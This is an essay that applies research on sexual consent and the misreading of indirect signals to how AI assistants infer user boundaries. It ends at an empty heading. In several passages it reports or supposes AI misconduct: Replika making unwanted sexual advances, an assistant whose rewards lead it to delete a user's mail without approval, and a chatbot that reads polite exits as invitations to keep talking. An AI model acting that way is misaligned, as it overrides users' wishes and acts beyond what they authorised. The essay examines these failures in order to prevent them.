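# Lessons from consent communication research for AI assistants that infer user boundaries

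## What consent is, and how it applies to an AI assistant

Consent is a person's willingness to have another party do a particular thing with, to or for them. Psychologists and public health researchers have studied it most closely in sexual encounters, where people rarely say in full what they are willing to do and a wrong guess can cause serious harm. AI assistants are programs built on language models that hold conversations and act on a user's files and accounts. They have to make related guesses about what a user is willing to let them do.

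Suppose a user connects an assistant to an email account and types "tidy my inbox". The assistant can sort messages into folders, archive old ones, unsubscribe from mailing lists, or delete messages, none of which the user mentioned. The request surely covers sorting and probably covers deleting expired discount codes. It probably does not cover deleting a ten-year-old exchange with a relative, though some users would want that deleted too. The user's boundary is the limit of what they are willing to have the assistant do, say or remember, and it lies somewhere in that range. The assistant can ask where it lies, or infer it from what the user has said and done.

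### Three senses of the word

People use "consent" to mean three different things. *The Complexities of Sexual Consent* (Muehlenhard, Humphreys and colleagues, 2016), a review of research mostly on college students in the United States and Canada, distinguishes an internal state of willingness, an act of explicit agreement, and behaviour that someone else interprets as willingness. *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships* (Willis, Murray and Jozkowski, 2021) makes the same division into feelings, communication and perceptions.

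Internal consent is a person's actual willingness. Nobody else can observe it, so Muehlenhard and colleagues think a law or campus policy based on it alone would be unworkable. Expressed consent is the words or acts that signal the person's willingness, whether plainly or vaguely. Consent perception is the other party's judgement, from signals and context, that the person is willing. Lawyers call some of these judgements "implied consent", but Muehlenhard and colleagues prefer "inferred" because the person may have done nothing to imply consent, and the presumption is entirely the observer's.

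In the inbox case, internal consent is whatever the user would accept losing, expressed consent is the user's three-word request, and consent perception is the assistant's conclusion that "tidy" includes "delete". Only the request is visible to both the user and the assistant.

Feeling willing and communicating it are related but distinct. Willis and Smith (2021), in *Sexual Consent Across Diverse Behaviors and Contexts*, surveyed 658 adults in Britain and the United States about 20 sexual behaviours and settings. Feelings of willingness and active communication of it correlated at 0.67, whereas earlier studies had found weak to moderate correlations. Even the higher figure leaves more than half of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other, and each participant rated both from memory of the same event, which tends to raise the correlation. Willis and Smith also use a narrow definition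 that ties willingness to a specific act, partner and setting. Applied to an AI assistant that manages email, this definition would treat willingness to have messages archived as separate from willingness to have them deleted.

Willingness also differs from desire. Muehlenhard and colleagues give everyday examples: a person may want to skip work to see friends but be unwilling to, or may not want to do the housework but be willing to. People likewise agree to sex they do not much want and decline sex they do want. A user's recorded complaints about clutter give an assistant much stronger evidence that the user wants less clutter than that the user is willing to lose the messages.

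*Defining and Measuring Sexual Consent* (Anyadike-Danes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 33 studies of unwanted sexual experiences among university students and found that only three defined consent. The others left readers and participants to supply their own meaning, so two findings about "consent" may well concern different things.

### Explicit and implicit signals

A signal of willingness is either verbal or nonverbal, and either explicit or implicit. An explicit signal states agreement or refusal directly, while an implicit one leaves the other party to infer it. Explicit signals can be nonverbal. Harris, Morgenroth and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample*, count a nod in answer to "Can I kiss you?" as explicit agreement. Many spoken hints, meanwhile, are implicit. Hickman and Muehlenhard proposed a grid of these four categories in 1999 and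 discussed a fifth, "no response", for people who let something happen without objecting. The middle column of the table below follows the survey items that Willis and colleagues gave to couples, and the right-hand column adapts them to the inbox.

| Signal | Between sexual partners | From a user to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, verbal | Saying "I want to have sex" | "Delete every newsletter older than a year" |
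| Implicit, verbal | Asking the partner to get a condom | "I never read these newsletters" |
| Explicit, nonverbal | Starting the act oneself | Clicking "approve" beside a proposed deletion |
| Implicit, nonverbal | Eye contact, a touch on the arm | Having deleted twenty newsletters by hand that week |
| No response | Not resisting or stopping the act | Not replying when the assistant announces a plan |

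People commonly take the bottom row as a yes. Willis and colleagues advise against this because passivity does not reliably reflect willingness.

In Hickman and Muehlenhard's survey, students rated direct verbal statements as the most indicative of their consent but the least used. They rated not resisting as the least indicative, even though it was the most used. Muehlenhard and colleagues explain this apparent paradox with conditional probability. An observer needs to know the chance that a person who behaves in a certain way is willing, P(consent | behaviour), which is different from the chance that a willing person behaves that way, P(behaviour | consent). Most users who are content with an assistant's plan will let it run without comment, but so will users who are away from their computers, so silence alone doesn't show that a user consents.

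Muehlenhard and colleagues want observers to treat implicit cues as signs that a person is more likely to be willing, never as agreements. Going home with someone from a bar, for example, makes it more likely that a person is willing to have sex, but an observer who treats it as an agreement will conclude that the matter is settled unless the person takes it back.

### Affirmative consent

Affirmative consent is a standard under which only an expressed yes counts as consent, so not saying no isn't enough. *Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) traces it to legal scholarship of the 1980s. In 1991 Antioch College, a private American college, became the first institution to write it into a code. The rival slogan of the period, "No Means No", came from a Canadian student campaign, and critics objected that it made women responsible for refusing. In 2014 California required its universities to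 adopt an affirmative standard, and New York followed.

The standard requires an initiator to assume that the other person is unwilling until that person signals otherwise, whereas the traditional sexual script has the initiator assume willingness until the other person objects. The standard reverses this default for practical reasons: someone who is frightened, confused, drunk or asleep may be unwilling and still say nothing, and some acts are over before anyone could refuse them.

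What counts as consent is still disputed. Antioch required people to ask and answer aloud at each level of sexual behaviour, while California and the Canadian Criminal Code accept nonverbal agreement. Muehlenhard and colleagues see a problem with accepting nonverbal agreement, because some people read flirting, drinking or revealing clothes as agreement. If such behaviour can count, the affirmative standard starts to resemble the script it was meant to replace. They also doubt that assuming unwillingness until someone agrees suits every act. In North America, for example, a brief touch on the arm needs no prior permission. They suspect that most couples gradually move from assuming unwillingness to assuming willingness for a kiss or a caress, usually without discussing it, though each partner keeps the right to refuse. *Online Dating as Context to Design Sexual Consent Technology* (Zytko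 and Furlo, 2023) describes affirmative consent as historically under-adopted by the general public.

Some of an assistant's actions are like the touch on the arm, in that users don't expect to be asked first. For example, a user who wants an inbox tidied doesn't expect the assistant to ask before opening it. Deciding which other actions belong in this class is hard, and conventions for software that acts on a person's behalf are too new to settle it.

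### Two lists that took the standard into computing

Even an explicit yes may be worth little if the person gave it under threat, or without knowing what it was for. Sex educators teach the conditions for a good yes with the acronym FRIES. In the version that KCSARC's *Consent is as easy as FRIES* (2023) sets out, from a sexual assault resource centre in Washington State, consent is:

- freely given, so that nobody pressures or manipulates the person into it;
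- reversible at any time;
- informed, meaning that the person understands what the yes is for;
- enthusiastic, in that both people desire it;
- specific to the circumstance, with no assumption about the future.

Miami University's *Consent Education* page recommends the model to students with the warning that it is "not a perfect representation" of consent.

Strengers, Sadowski and colleagues (2021), in *What Can HCI Learn from Sexual Consent?*, brought FRIES into human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use technology. They applied it to games played with the body, smart devices that try to persuade their owners, and intimate interactions with humanlike machines. They also added a procedure from erotic play that includes safewords and traffic-light signals. They criticised the single yes that companies collect at sign-up. *How sexual consent can help us design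 better technology* (Nickels, 2021) summarises a companion article by Sadowski and Strengers as proposing an open dialogue instead.

Im and colleagues drew up their own list for social media the same year. They define affirmative consent as voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. "Voluntary" covers both the "freely given" and "enthusiastic" parts of FRIES, and "revertible" means that a person can revoke consent at any time. The new item, "unburdensome", means that saying no must not be so hard that a person gives in and says yes. Their example is online harassment, where a target must block or report attackers one at a time, which becomes hopeless when there are hundreds.

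This addition may matter more for an assistant than anything in FRIES. A user facing a fortieth permission prompt (a request to approve or deny one specific action) can approve with one click, but to refuse must stop and work out what the action is. The resulting approval is explicit but nearly worthless. The enthusiasm requirement, however, suits assistants poorly. It is contested even for sex, because people often willingly have sex they do not particularly want. Few people feel enthusiastic about a task like archiving email, so willingness is enough.

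Hine (2021), in *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems*, goes furthest in explicitly applying sexual consent to AI. Her model, taken from the rules of American universities, requires that consent be affirmative, adequately informed, open to withdrawal, and part of a continuing dialogue. Because consent must be informed, she argues, a platform that learns its system is harming a user in ways the user did not foresee must tell the user and invite them to reconsider. In her view, users who agree to a service that carries a risk have not consented to the harm. She proposes short educational modules before a person may use a platform, refreshers about once a year, and an independent body with power to fine violators. She concedes that the scale would be unprecedented, since Facebook alone had 2.7 billion monthly users in 2020, and that a lesson for each small change to a search algorithm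 would burden everyone needlessly.

Hine wrote her proposal with recommendation feeds and targeted advertising in mind. Users say yes or no to the system as a whole, so she describes consent to technology as "always a yes-or-no choice, removing ambiguity". That no longer holds once people give software instructions in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. Even a user who has passed an excellent course on AI assistants may not have told the assistant whether "tidy" means "delete".

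### Where an assistant meets a boundary

Boundaries come up in three parts of an assistant's work: the actions it takes for the user, the content of the conversation, and the personal information it remembers.

Actions have changed most since these frameworks appeared. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), describes how one high-level request can trigger many smaller actions across several services and other agents, with retries and fallbacks, while the user is away. The user agreed to the request without being shown these smaller actions. The actions can also affect people who never dealt with the assistant, such as those whose messages are in the user's inbox, and the survey leaves open whose consent should govern these effects.

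A user may or may not consent to having a particular conversation with an assistant. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined complaints about Replika, a companion chatbot, from users who received sexual advances they had not agreed to. The study applied Im and colleagues' five properties of consent. Users might not understand how much sexual content the chatbot could produce or how readily it would start, so their consent was not informed. They struggled to change the subject once the sexual content had begun, so their consent was not revertible either. A milder version of this problem can arise with any assistant, for instance when a user wants help wording a condolence letter and gets grief counselling.

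When an assistant remembers information, a user's consent to its first use may not cover later ones. A user who mentions an illness so that the assistant can draft a note to an employer may not be willing to have it come up next month in a conversation about holidays. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that in AI training, people can agree to the first use of their personal data but cannot meaningfully agree to all the outputs it may later make possible. Kovacs and Jain, in *Informed consent*, draw on feminist thinking about sexual consent to repair the consent rules of data protection law, because they regard a person's data as closely entangled with the body. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already uses similar language, requiring an unambiguous indication of agreement where a company relies on consent to process personal data.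 *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) finds little guidance on how to obtain this indication. It proposes following the approach to sexual consent that the European Court of Human Rights took in 2003, under which the lack of an explicit no does not amount to agreement.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A sexual partner and an AI assistant face problems with the same structure, since both have to act on someone's willingness without being able to observe it. Their signals are incomplete, a yes to one thing is weak evidence of a yes to the next, and silence is ambiguous. Asking explicitly would help both, though both have reasons not to. Pressure can also invalidate a yes in either setting, as when a company requires people to accept an unwanted feature in order to use a service they need.

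Affirmative consent is an imperfect fit for assistants because it puts the duty to obtain a yes on the initiator, and the initiator is usually the user, who grants some authority simply by asking. An assistant that treated every step of "tidy my inbox" as forbidden until the user approved it would misread the request. But that authority is limited. If the user asked only for tidying and the assistant came up with the idea of deleting messages, then the assistant initiated the deletion, and the case for getting a yes first returns. The Replika complaints fit this pattern, since those users had chosen to chat with the program but had not chosen the sexual turn it took.

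The channel also differs, because sexual partners can watch each other. Muehlenhard and colleagues describe someone unbuttoning a partner's shirt and checking the partner's face and movements from one button to the next, which takes no time and interrupts nothing. An assistant mostly reads text, and may receive none while it works through an inbox, so research on how well people pick up a glance or a change of posture doesn't apply to it directly. But an assistant can ask explicit questions with less awkwardness. Saying "I consent to sexual intercourse" is clear but socially awkward, which is one reason people avoid it, whereas "Shall I delete these 340 newsletters?" is an ordinary question.

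Answering such a question takes attention, which makes the affirmative standard hard to apply to an agent on a long task. The agent may make thousands of small decisions, far more than any user could carefully approve one by one. Im and colleagues warned that requiring complicated consent steps everywhere would be extraordinarily burdensome, and they were considering only social media. They also expected their framework to work best between people, and found that it did not clearly explain problems such as misinformation, where the troubling relation is between a person and an object. An assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it converses like a person but the user owns or rents it like a tool. Read literally, their framework is also too strict for an assistant. They count any online action that violates any one of the five properties as harassment, so an assistant that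 filed a message in the wrong folder would be harassing its user.

The biggest difference is in the stakes, since an unwanted file edit is far less serious than a sexual assault. The causes also differ. Muehlenhard and colleagues conclude that in most sexual assaults the man knows the woman has not consented and continues anyway, rather than misunderstanding her. Much of the consent literature is therefore about disregard, entitlement and violence, and is of little use in designing an email tool. The narrower body of work on how people signal, read and check willingness when they mean to respect it does apply to AI assistants.

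Because the stakes are lower, an assistant can also often act first, show the user the result, and undo the action if the user objects. Sexual partners do not have this option. A man who touches a woman to find out whether she is interested has already touched her, and if she is not, clearing up the mistake does not undo the touch. An assistant can return five hundred archived messages to the inbox in seconds, but it cannot recall an email that a client has already read or restore a trash folder it has permanently emptied.

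## Reading indirect signals, and why they are misread

Before taking an irreversible step, a person has to judge whether the other person is willing, usually from indirect signals alone. Researchers disagree about how well people read such signals. Some think that unwanted sexual advances often start with an honest mistake, typically a man taking a woman's friendliness for sexual interest. Others think that people understand indirect refusals well, and that men who say they misunderstood are mostly making excuses.

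The two positions imply different remedies for an AI assistant. If indirect signals are hard to read, the assistant should rely on them less. If they are easy to read but people misread them when doing so benefits them, developers should examine how training rewards the assistant for guessing that the user would say yes.

Some of the ambiguity is deliberate. According to *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, a person whose direct advance fails may seem less desirable afterwards, and open sexual signalling can give someone a reputation for promiscuity. A vague signal is safer, and the sender can use the other person's reaction to decide whether to show more interest or less. Users have milder reasons to be vague with an assistant, and often they haven't decided what they want.

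### Friendliness taken for sexual interest

The psychologist Antonia Abbey published the first laboratory study of the problem in 1982. *The Relationship Between Men's Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women's Sexual Intent* (Rerick, Livingston and Singer, 2025) retells an anecdote from her paper. Abbey and some women friends chatted with two men in a bar between songs, then left the table when they realised how badly the men had misread them.

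*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) describes an experiment in which a man and a woman who had never met talked briefly while another man and woman watched through one-way glass. All four then rated the talkers' sexual intentions. The men saw somewhat more sexual intent in the woman than the women did. But the average ratings all fell well below the middle of the scale, so even the men did not see a great deal of it.

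Other researchers found the same difference using photographs, videos and short written scenes, though it can be small. Haselton and Buss asked 217 students to rate how much sexual interest eight behaviours showed, such as smiling at someone at a party or touching their arm. On a seven-point scale, men's ratings averaged 3.70 and women's 3.39.

When men and women rate women's sexual interest differently, the difference does not show who is wrong, because nobody can measure a woman's actual intent directly. Haselton and Buss point out that women may understate their own interest to protect their reputations, and may overstate the interest of other women, whom they see as rivals. They therefore suggest counting men's ratings as mistaken only when they are higher than both women's ratings of themselves and women's ratings of other women. *Do Men Overperceive Women’s Sexual Interest?* suggests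 that women understate their intentions and men judge them about right. In its experiments, men kept to their ratings even when they had an incentive to tell the truth, so they were probably not exaggerating for show, though their ratings could still be wrong.

Attempts to repeat the finding outside the United States have had mixed results. *Evidence of systematic bias in sexual over- and underperception* (2014), which asked 308 Norwegian students about real incidents, strongly supported it. *Do (non-American) Men Over-Estimate Women's Sexual Intentions?* covers samples from Chile, Spain and France, where men gave somewhat higher ratings overall. The difference shrank when the researchers removed one item from the questionnaire, and in some of the countries it disappeared. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, reported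 on a study that found no male bias and suggested that flawed methods might have produced the earlier results.

The research has also mostly studied young adults. Obrecht and Agrillo (2026), in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, reviewed 83 studies and found that the participants' average age was 22.9. Before 2014, every sample had an average age between 18 and 26. The reviewers found no attempt to replicate the bias specifically in people over 40. One study found more misperception in a group with an average age of 44, but the experimenters had also made the test materials more ambiguous for that group, so the difference may have had nothing to do with age.

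Obrecht and Agrillo also list contrary findings. Men in long-term relationships tend to underestimate their partner's interest, and some studies found no robust bias after controlling for how open people were to casual sex. The evidence therefore best supports the limited claim that young men judging young women they hardly know tend to see somewhat more sexual interest than the women report.

### Seeing one's own interest in someone else

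The Association for Psychological Science's *Just Not That Into You*, a summary of work by Anthony Lee and colleagues, distinguishes two errors in judging other people's interest. A person can fail to tell more interested people from less interested ones, or can guess too high or too low on average. Someone can rank ten acquaintances perfectly by interest and still overestimate how interested each one is.

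Lee and colleagues think projection may explain the average error better than any evolved difference between the sexes. People who project assume that others feel as they do. Men tend to report more interest in a given partner than women do, so if both sexes projected equally, men would still overestimate more often.

Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, tested how well people judge a date's interest at a speed-dating event with 67 people and 277 dates. After each four-minute date, both people recorded whether they wanted another date and whether they thought the other person did. Men said yes to 44% of their dates and women to 26%. Men guessed less accurately when they were interested in the woman than when they were not, while women were right about half the time either way. Interested men also overestimated their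 date's interest more than interested women did.

Samara and colleagues also argue that uninterested men were detecting something real, but a man could have matched their accuracy without any insight. When these men predicted that the woman was uninterested too, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% if they had guessed "yes" at random as often as women say it. Women turned down 74% of their dates, so a man who predicted "no" every time would also have been right 74% of the time.

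A simpler explanation is that people mostly guessed from their own feelings. This worked well for uninterested men because the right answer was usually "no". It helped women little because their dates were split almost evenly between yes and no. The study measured interest in a second date, which is very different from willingness to have sex.

Desire may also change which signals people attend to. *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes* (Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt, 2026) distinguishes global cues from specific ones. Clothing is a global cue, since everyone in the room sees the same dress. A facial expression can be a specific cue, aimed at one person at one moment, so it is better evidence of how a woman feels towards a particular man.

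In one experiment, 284 heterosexual men looked at pairs of photographs of the same woman and chose the one in which she was more likely to be flirting with them. In the easy pairs, one photograph combined revealing clothes with a flirtatious face and the other casual clothes with a rejecting face. In the hard pairs, the flirtatious face went with casual clothes and the rejecting face with revealing ones. The men judged 52 pairs, listened to an erotic recording for five and a half minutes, and judged 52 more.

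On the hard pairs, the error rate rose from 11% before the recording to 14% after it, while on the easy pairs it stayed at 5%. The men also answered faster the second time. Every participant heard the recording, so tiredness or haste could account for some of the change. Even after the recording, the men judged by the face rather than the dress in 86% of the hard pairs.

Rerick and colleagues asked 180 male students to rate the sexual intent behind various behaviours by a woman. Men who reported more arousal, or who thought themselves more attractive, saw more sexual intent. But they reported their arousal and attractiveness after making the ratings, so imagining an interested woman may have aroused them, rather than arousal leading them to see more intent.

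None of these experiments involved software, and a language model has no sexual interest to project, but an assistant could make a similar error. If it has already drafted a plan for an inbox, it might take a lukewarm reply as approval because that reading fits the plan. Assistants can also receive both global and specific cues. A specific remark about the messages on the screen, such as "hmm, not those ones", should normally count for more than a stored note that the user likes a tidy inbox, which applies to every message.

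### How people refuse without saying no

The other side of the dispute draws on recordings of ordinary talk. Conversation analysts transcribe these in detail, including pauses of a fraction of a second, to learn how speakers understand one another. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) applied the findings of this research to sexual refusal, objecting to courses that taught young women to prevent date rape by saying a clear, unexplained "no".

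Hardly anyone refuses that way. In one of Kitzinger and Frith's examples, Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. She pauses for four-tenths of a second, says "well", says it would be great, and explains that she has already promised someone else. She never says no, but the refusal is obvious. Kitzinger and Frith identify four common features of such refusals. The right-hand column below adapts them to a user whose assistant has offered to delete some old receipts.

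| Feature | What it does | A user's version |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Puts off the answer | A long gap before replying |
| Preface | Signals that a difficulty is coming | "Hmm, well…" |
| Palliative | Softens the refusal with thanks, praise or a partial yes | "That would be useful at some point" |
| Account | Gives a reason, usually that the person can't | "My accountant might still need them" |

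A single indirect signal can be enough to convey a refusal. Speakers who hear a silence of about two-tenths of a second after an invitation often treat it as the start of a refusal and hurry to improve the offer. A weak yes can also count as a refusal. In one recording, a person asks another to make a phone call that evening, gets a quiet "yeah", and answers "please", as though the other had declined. Real acceptances tend to come at once, often before the invitation has finished.

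In focus groups with 58 female school and university students, Kitzinger and Frith found that the women knew these conventions well. They described a flat no to sex as rude, arrogant or embarrassing. They preferred to give reasons that made sex impossible, such as feeling ill or having nowhere to go, rather than reasons that made it unwanted. Many recommended saying "not yet". Kitzinger and Frith conclude that these are normal refusals, and that men use and understand the same conventions elsewhere in their lives. They argue that telling women to say "no" outright can do harm, because it suggests that every other refusal is open to doubt.

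They acknowledge that they knew of no research using recordings of real sexual refusals, so they argue from recorded dinner invitations and from women's accounts of what they would say. The recordings show how the listener reacted, but the method cannot establish what the speaker actually wanted.

The word "no" is not a perfect guide to willingness either. Kitzinger and Frith cite surveys in which about 40% of female American undergraduates said they had told a date they did not want sex when they were willing. This does not justify ignoring a no, because a partner cannot tell which refusals are sincere and would override those too.

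Kitzinger and Frith could only argue that men understand indirect refusals. In *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006) asked young men about this in two focus groups. The men recognised refusals that did not contain the word "no", including very subtle nonverbal ones. In *If a girl doesn't say ‘no’…*, O'Byrne, Hansen and Rapley (2008) examined how young men accounted for rape. The men resorted to the claim that a man might not have known, which the researchers treat as a way of excusing him.

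*What constitutes a reasonable belief in consent* calls it well established that both men and women use and understand very subtle signs of consent and refusal. It cites the studies by Kitzinger and Frith and by O'Byrne and colleagues in support, so it does not independently confirm their findings. Two focus groups can show that young men are able to recognise a soft refusal when they discuss one calmly, but not that the same men would notice it when they wanted a yes.

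Overperception researchers and conversation analysts have largely studied different moments. In most overperception studies, a woman smiles or touches someone's arm without having been asked anything, and the man has to guess what it means. Conversation analysts study what people say after an invitation, when both speakers know that an answer is due. "Well, it'd be great, but" is easier to interpret than a smile at a party because it answers a question. Both sides could be right about the moments they studied.

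Something similar probably holds for assistants. Like the smile, a user's complaints about clutter are ambiguous, and may or may not bear on deletion. But if the assistant proposes deleting the receipts and the user replies, "my accountant might still need them," that is a refusal, and the assistant should treat it as one even though the user never said no. Users may be blunter with software than with a dinner host, since they have less reason to spare its feelings. If so, soft refusals will be rarer but just as meaningful.

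### What observers make of silence

*The Effectiveness of Affirmative Sexual Consent Cues* (Upadhyay, Lavis and Proeve, 2025) compared silence with both kinds of refusal. Australian students each read one of three versions of a scene in which a woman, Amy, initiates sex with a man, Jeff. They then answered 13 questions about how far the characters consented, and others about how much Jeff was to blame. The abstract gives the sample size as 167, but the description of the participants gives it as 148. Higher scores in the table mean more perceived consent or more blame.

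| Jeff's behaviour | Perceived consent | Women's ratings of consent | Men's ratings of consent | Blame placed on Jeff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear signal | 35.02 | 32.94 | 39.60 | 30.47 |
| Implicit refusal: tries to keep his clothes on, avoids eye contact, looks uninterested | 26.52 | 25.97 | 30.80 | 25.80 |
| Explicit refusal: moves her hand, pushes her away, shakes his head | 26.57 | 25.89 | 28.58 | 22.04 |

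Readers saw almost the same amount of consent in the implicit refusal as in the explicit one, and much more when Jeff gave no clear signal. In this experiment, people understood an indirect refusal but read the lack of a clear signal as closer to agreement. The scores are relative, so the higher score does not mean that readers thought Jeff had said yes.

Readers also blamed Jeff more after an implicit refusal than after an explicit one, although they had understood both. When they ranked the signals by how well each would communicate refusal, they put pushing someone away first and avoiding eye contact last. They evidently thought that Jeff should have been clearer. Kitzinger and Frith warned against this attitude, which an assistant's designers could easily adopt by blaming users for not typing "stop".

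Upadhyay and colleagues made the implicit refusal easier to spot than it might be in life. Their scene put three signs together, and a written scene includes only the details its author chooses. A real partner has to pick those signs out from everything else going on, often as they accumulate over an encounter. Men rated every version as more consensual than women did, but only 36 men took part, about a dozen per version.

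The Australian result suggests that observers lean towards interpreting silence as a yes, although Muehlenhard and colleagues warn that silence is weak evidence of willingness. By analogy, designers have a reason to distrust any rule that lets an assistant continue unless the user objects.

### When a mistaken yes is the cheaper error

Haselton and Buss explain overperception by the consequences of two opposite mistakes. A false alarm is seeing willingness where there is none, and a missed chance is failing to see willingness that exists. Reducing one increases the other. Engineers face the same tradeoff with smoke detectors, which they set to go off too easily because an alarm over burnt toast is much less serious than an undetected fire.

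They propose, in error management theory, that natural selection set human judgement in a similar way. They argue that an ancestral man who pursued an uninterested woman lost some time and effort, while one who overlooked an interested woman lost a chance to have children. Selection would therefore have favoured men who overestimated women's interest. They predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who trusted the wrong man might have to raise a child alone. In their survey, women did rate men as more reluctant to commit than men rated other men (4.52 versus 3.96 on a seven-point scale).

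The reasoning comes down to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the other person is willing. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed chance. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does harm only if the person is unwilling. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

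*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and it makes sense to act when willingness is more likely than not. If a missed chance is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.25. The person then does best, by their own weighting of the two mistakes, to act even when the odds are nearly three to one against willingness. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed chance, the threshold rises to 0.9.

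Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, derive the rule from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signal from noise. They state it as the strength of evidence a person needs, which also depends on how common the thing being detected is. In one of their examples, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and failing to notice a snake is 50 times as bad as jumping away from a stick. A walker should then jump even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to produce what they see. In terms of *p*, a 2% chance of a snake is enough.

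The threshold is sound whether or not the evolutionary explanation is true. That explanation is harder to test because projection predicts much of the same behaviour. Haselton and Buss made one prediction of their own, that the bias would disappear when a man judged his sister, since he has no sexual opportunity to miss. A second study with 289 people supported this. But projection could also explain this result, since men are not attracted to their sisters.

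McKay and Efferson, who propose refinements to the theory, separate biased behaviour from biased belief. A man can estimate correctly that a woman is 30% likely to be interested and still approach her because he thinks a rebuff would do him little harm. In their view, the theory's new claim is that people avoid serious mistakes by holding distorted beliefs, so the man would come to believe she is probably interested. The difference matters for prevention because teaching a man to read faces might correct a false belief, but it won't change the behaviour of someone who already reads them correctly and doesn't mind being wrong.

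Error management theory also includes only the harm to the person guessing, but an unwanted advance harms the other person too, and usually more. Suppose a false alarm does a man 1 unit of harm and a missed chance does him 3, so that his threshold is 0.25. If the same false alarm does the woman 20 units of harm, the total is 21 and the threshold rises to 21/24, or about 0.88. A man who cares what happens to her should need much stronger evidence than one who cares only about himself, even if both read her equally well.

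### Whose costs set an assistant's threshold

Developers train assistants partly with rewards, which can shift an assistant's threshold for acting, much as selection is supposed to have done. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a user wants old receipts deleted. The user would find a wrong deletion nine times as bad as deleting the receipts by hand later, so the user's threshold is 0.9 and the assistant should keep the receipts. But suppose training rewarded finished jobs and barely penalized occasional unwanted deletions, so that a missed chance counted three times as much as a false alarm. The assistant's threshold would then be 0.25, and it would delete the receipts.

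Rewards for engagement could have the same effect in conversation. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking misses a chance to earn more when it lets a conversation end, and it faces little penalty for misjudging someone's wish to continue unless that person complains or leaves. It would then tend to read a polite "anyway, it's getting late" as an invitation to say more.

This argument is an analogy backed by arithmetic. It shows what a lopsided reward would favour, but not how lopsided real rewards are. Unlike natural selection, developers can also choose the penalties for different errors. They could penalise unwanted deletions heavily, though an assistant trained that way might avoid even archiving a newsletter. An assistant can also ask the user instead of guessing, though asking has drawbacks too.

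Developers could use McKay and Efferson's distinction to find out what has gone wrong by asking an assistant how likely a user is to want something, then comparing its estimate with what users say and what the assistant does. If users agree only 30% of the time, an assistant that estimates 90% is misreading them, while one that estimates 30% and goes ahead anyway has the wrong threshold for acting. More training on polite conversation might help correct the misreading, but fixing the threshold requires a different reward.

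### How well language models read indirect signals

Tests of language models from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about the first of these faults, misreading. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to compare sentences that mean what they literally say with sentences that mean something else in context. Mistral-large scored 83.61 on the direct sentences and 55.56 on the indirect ones, and most other models also did significantly worse on the indirect sentences. When the models answered wrongly, they usually confused the direct meaning with the indirect one. People did slightly better on indirect sentences than on direct ones.

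One model, Claude 3 Opus, showed the human pattern, and it was the strongest in the test. That suggests the weakness may fade as models improve, and all the models tested are now well out of date. A multiple-choice question also cues the model that there is something to interpret, unlike a user's passing remark.

An assistant may miss some of the evidence in a soft refusal. Writing can include prefaces, softening remarks and explanations, but it doesn't record a pause of two-tenths of a second. Longer gaps are visible, but they are as ambiguous as any other silence.

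In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a vaguer signal, dissatisfaction, from users' messages, and checked the results against the users' own reports. In English conversations, 17.8% of the labels recorded dissatisfaction. The score they used would be 100% for a perfect detector and about 17.8% for random guessing. Their best results were up to 15 points above the random level, or roughly 33%.

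Users' messages contain clues to unspoken dissatisfaction, but not enough for these methods to find it reliably. Comparing a message with the user's previous one seemed to help, which makes sense if unhappy users change how they write. However, dissatisfaction is only a rough proxy for unwillingness, since a user can dislike an assistant's prose and still want it to finish writing a letter.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) measured how often models failed to refuse when a user wanted help with acts such as tracking, harassing or coercing someone else, and varied what that person had consented to in the past. ChatGPT 5.2 was more cautious when the history contained nothing explicit, failing to refuse in 4.0% of those cases and in 10% to 11% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less cautious when there was no explicit history, failing to refuse in 5.2% of those cases, compared with 1.8%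 of cases where the person had consented in particular situations. These figures are weak evidence about how either model reads hesitation in its own user, because the rates are low and the models were weighing a harmful request as well as the other person's wishes.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested whether models detect conflicts between a user's messages without being alerted to them, as they must in ordinary use. In the test conversations, the user's latest message was incompatible with an earlier requirement, but the user had not said they were changing it. The models rarely detected the conflict and tended to follow the latest message. Even when asked to classify the messages, models frequently labelled real conflicts as normal dialogue.

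Suppose a user asks an assistant to keep all mail from their sister and, an hour later, to delete all mail from before 2020. The user may have changed their mind, or may have forgotten that the sister's mail goes back to 2015. An assistant that behaved like the models in this test would delete her older mail without asking. The men in Landwehr and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave a general impression more weight than the immediate signal. The models made roughly the opposite mistake by following the newest signal and failing to account for what the user had told them earlier.

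## Deciding whether to ask or to infer

An assistant will often be unsure of a user's boundaries even after reading their signals as well as it can. It can act on its best guess, ask the user, or leave the matter alone. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* predicts that asking for consent to every decision would fail as cookie banners have, because people habitually click such requests away. An assistant therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

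### The basic rule

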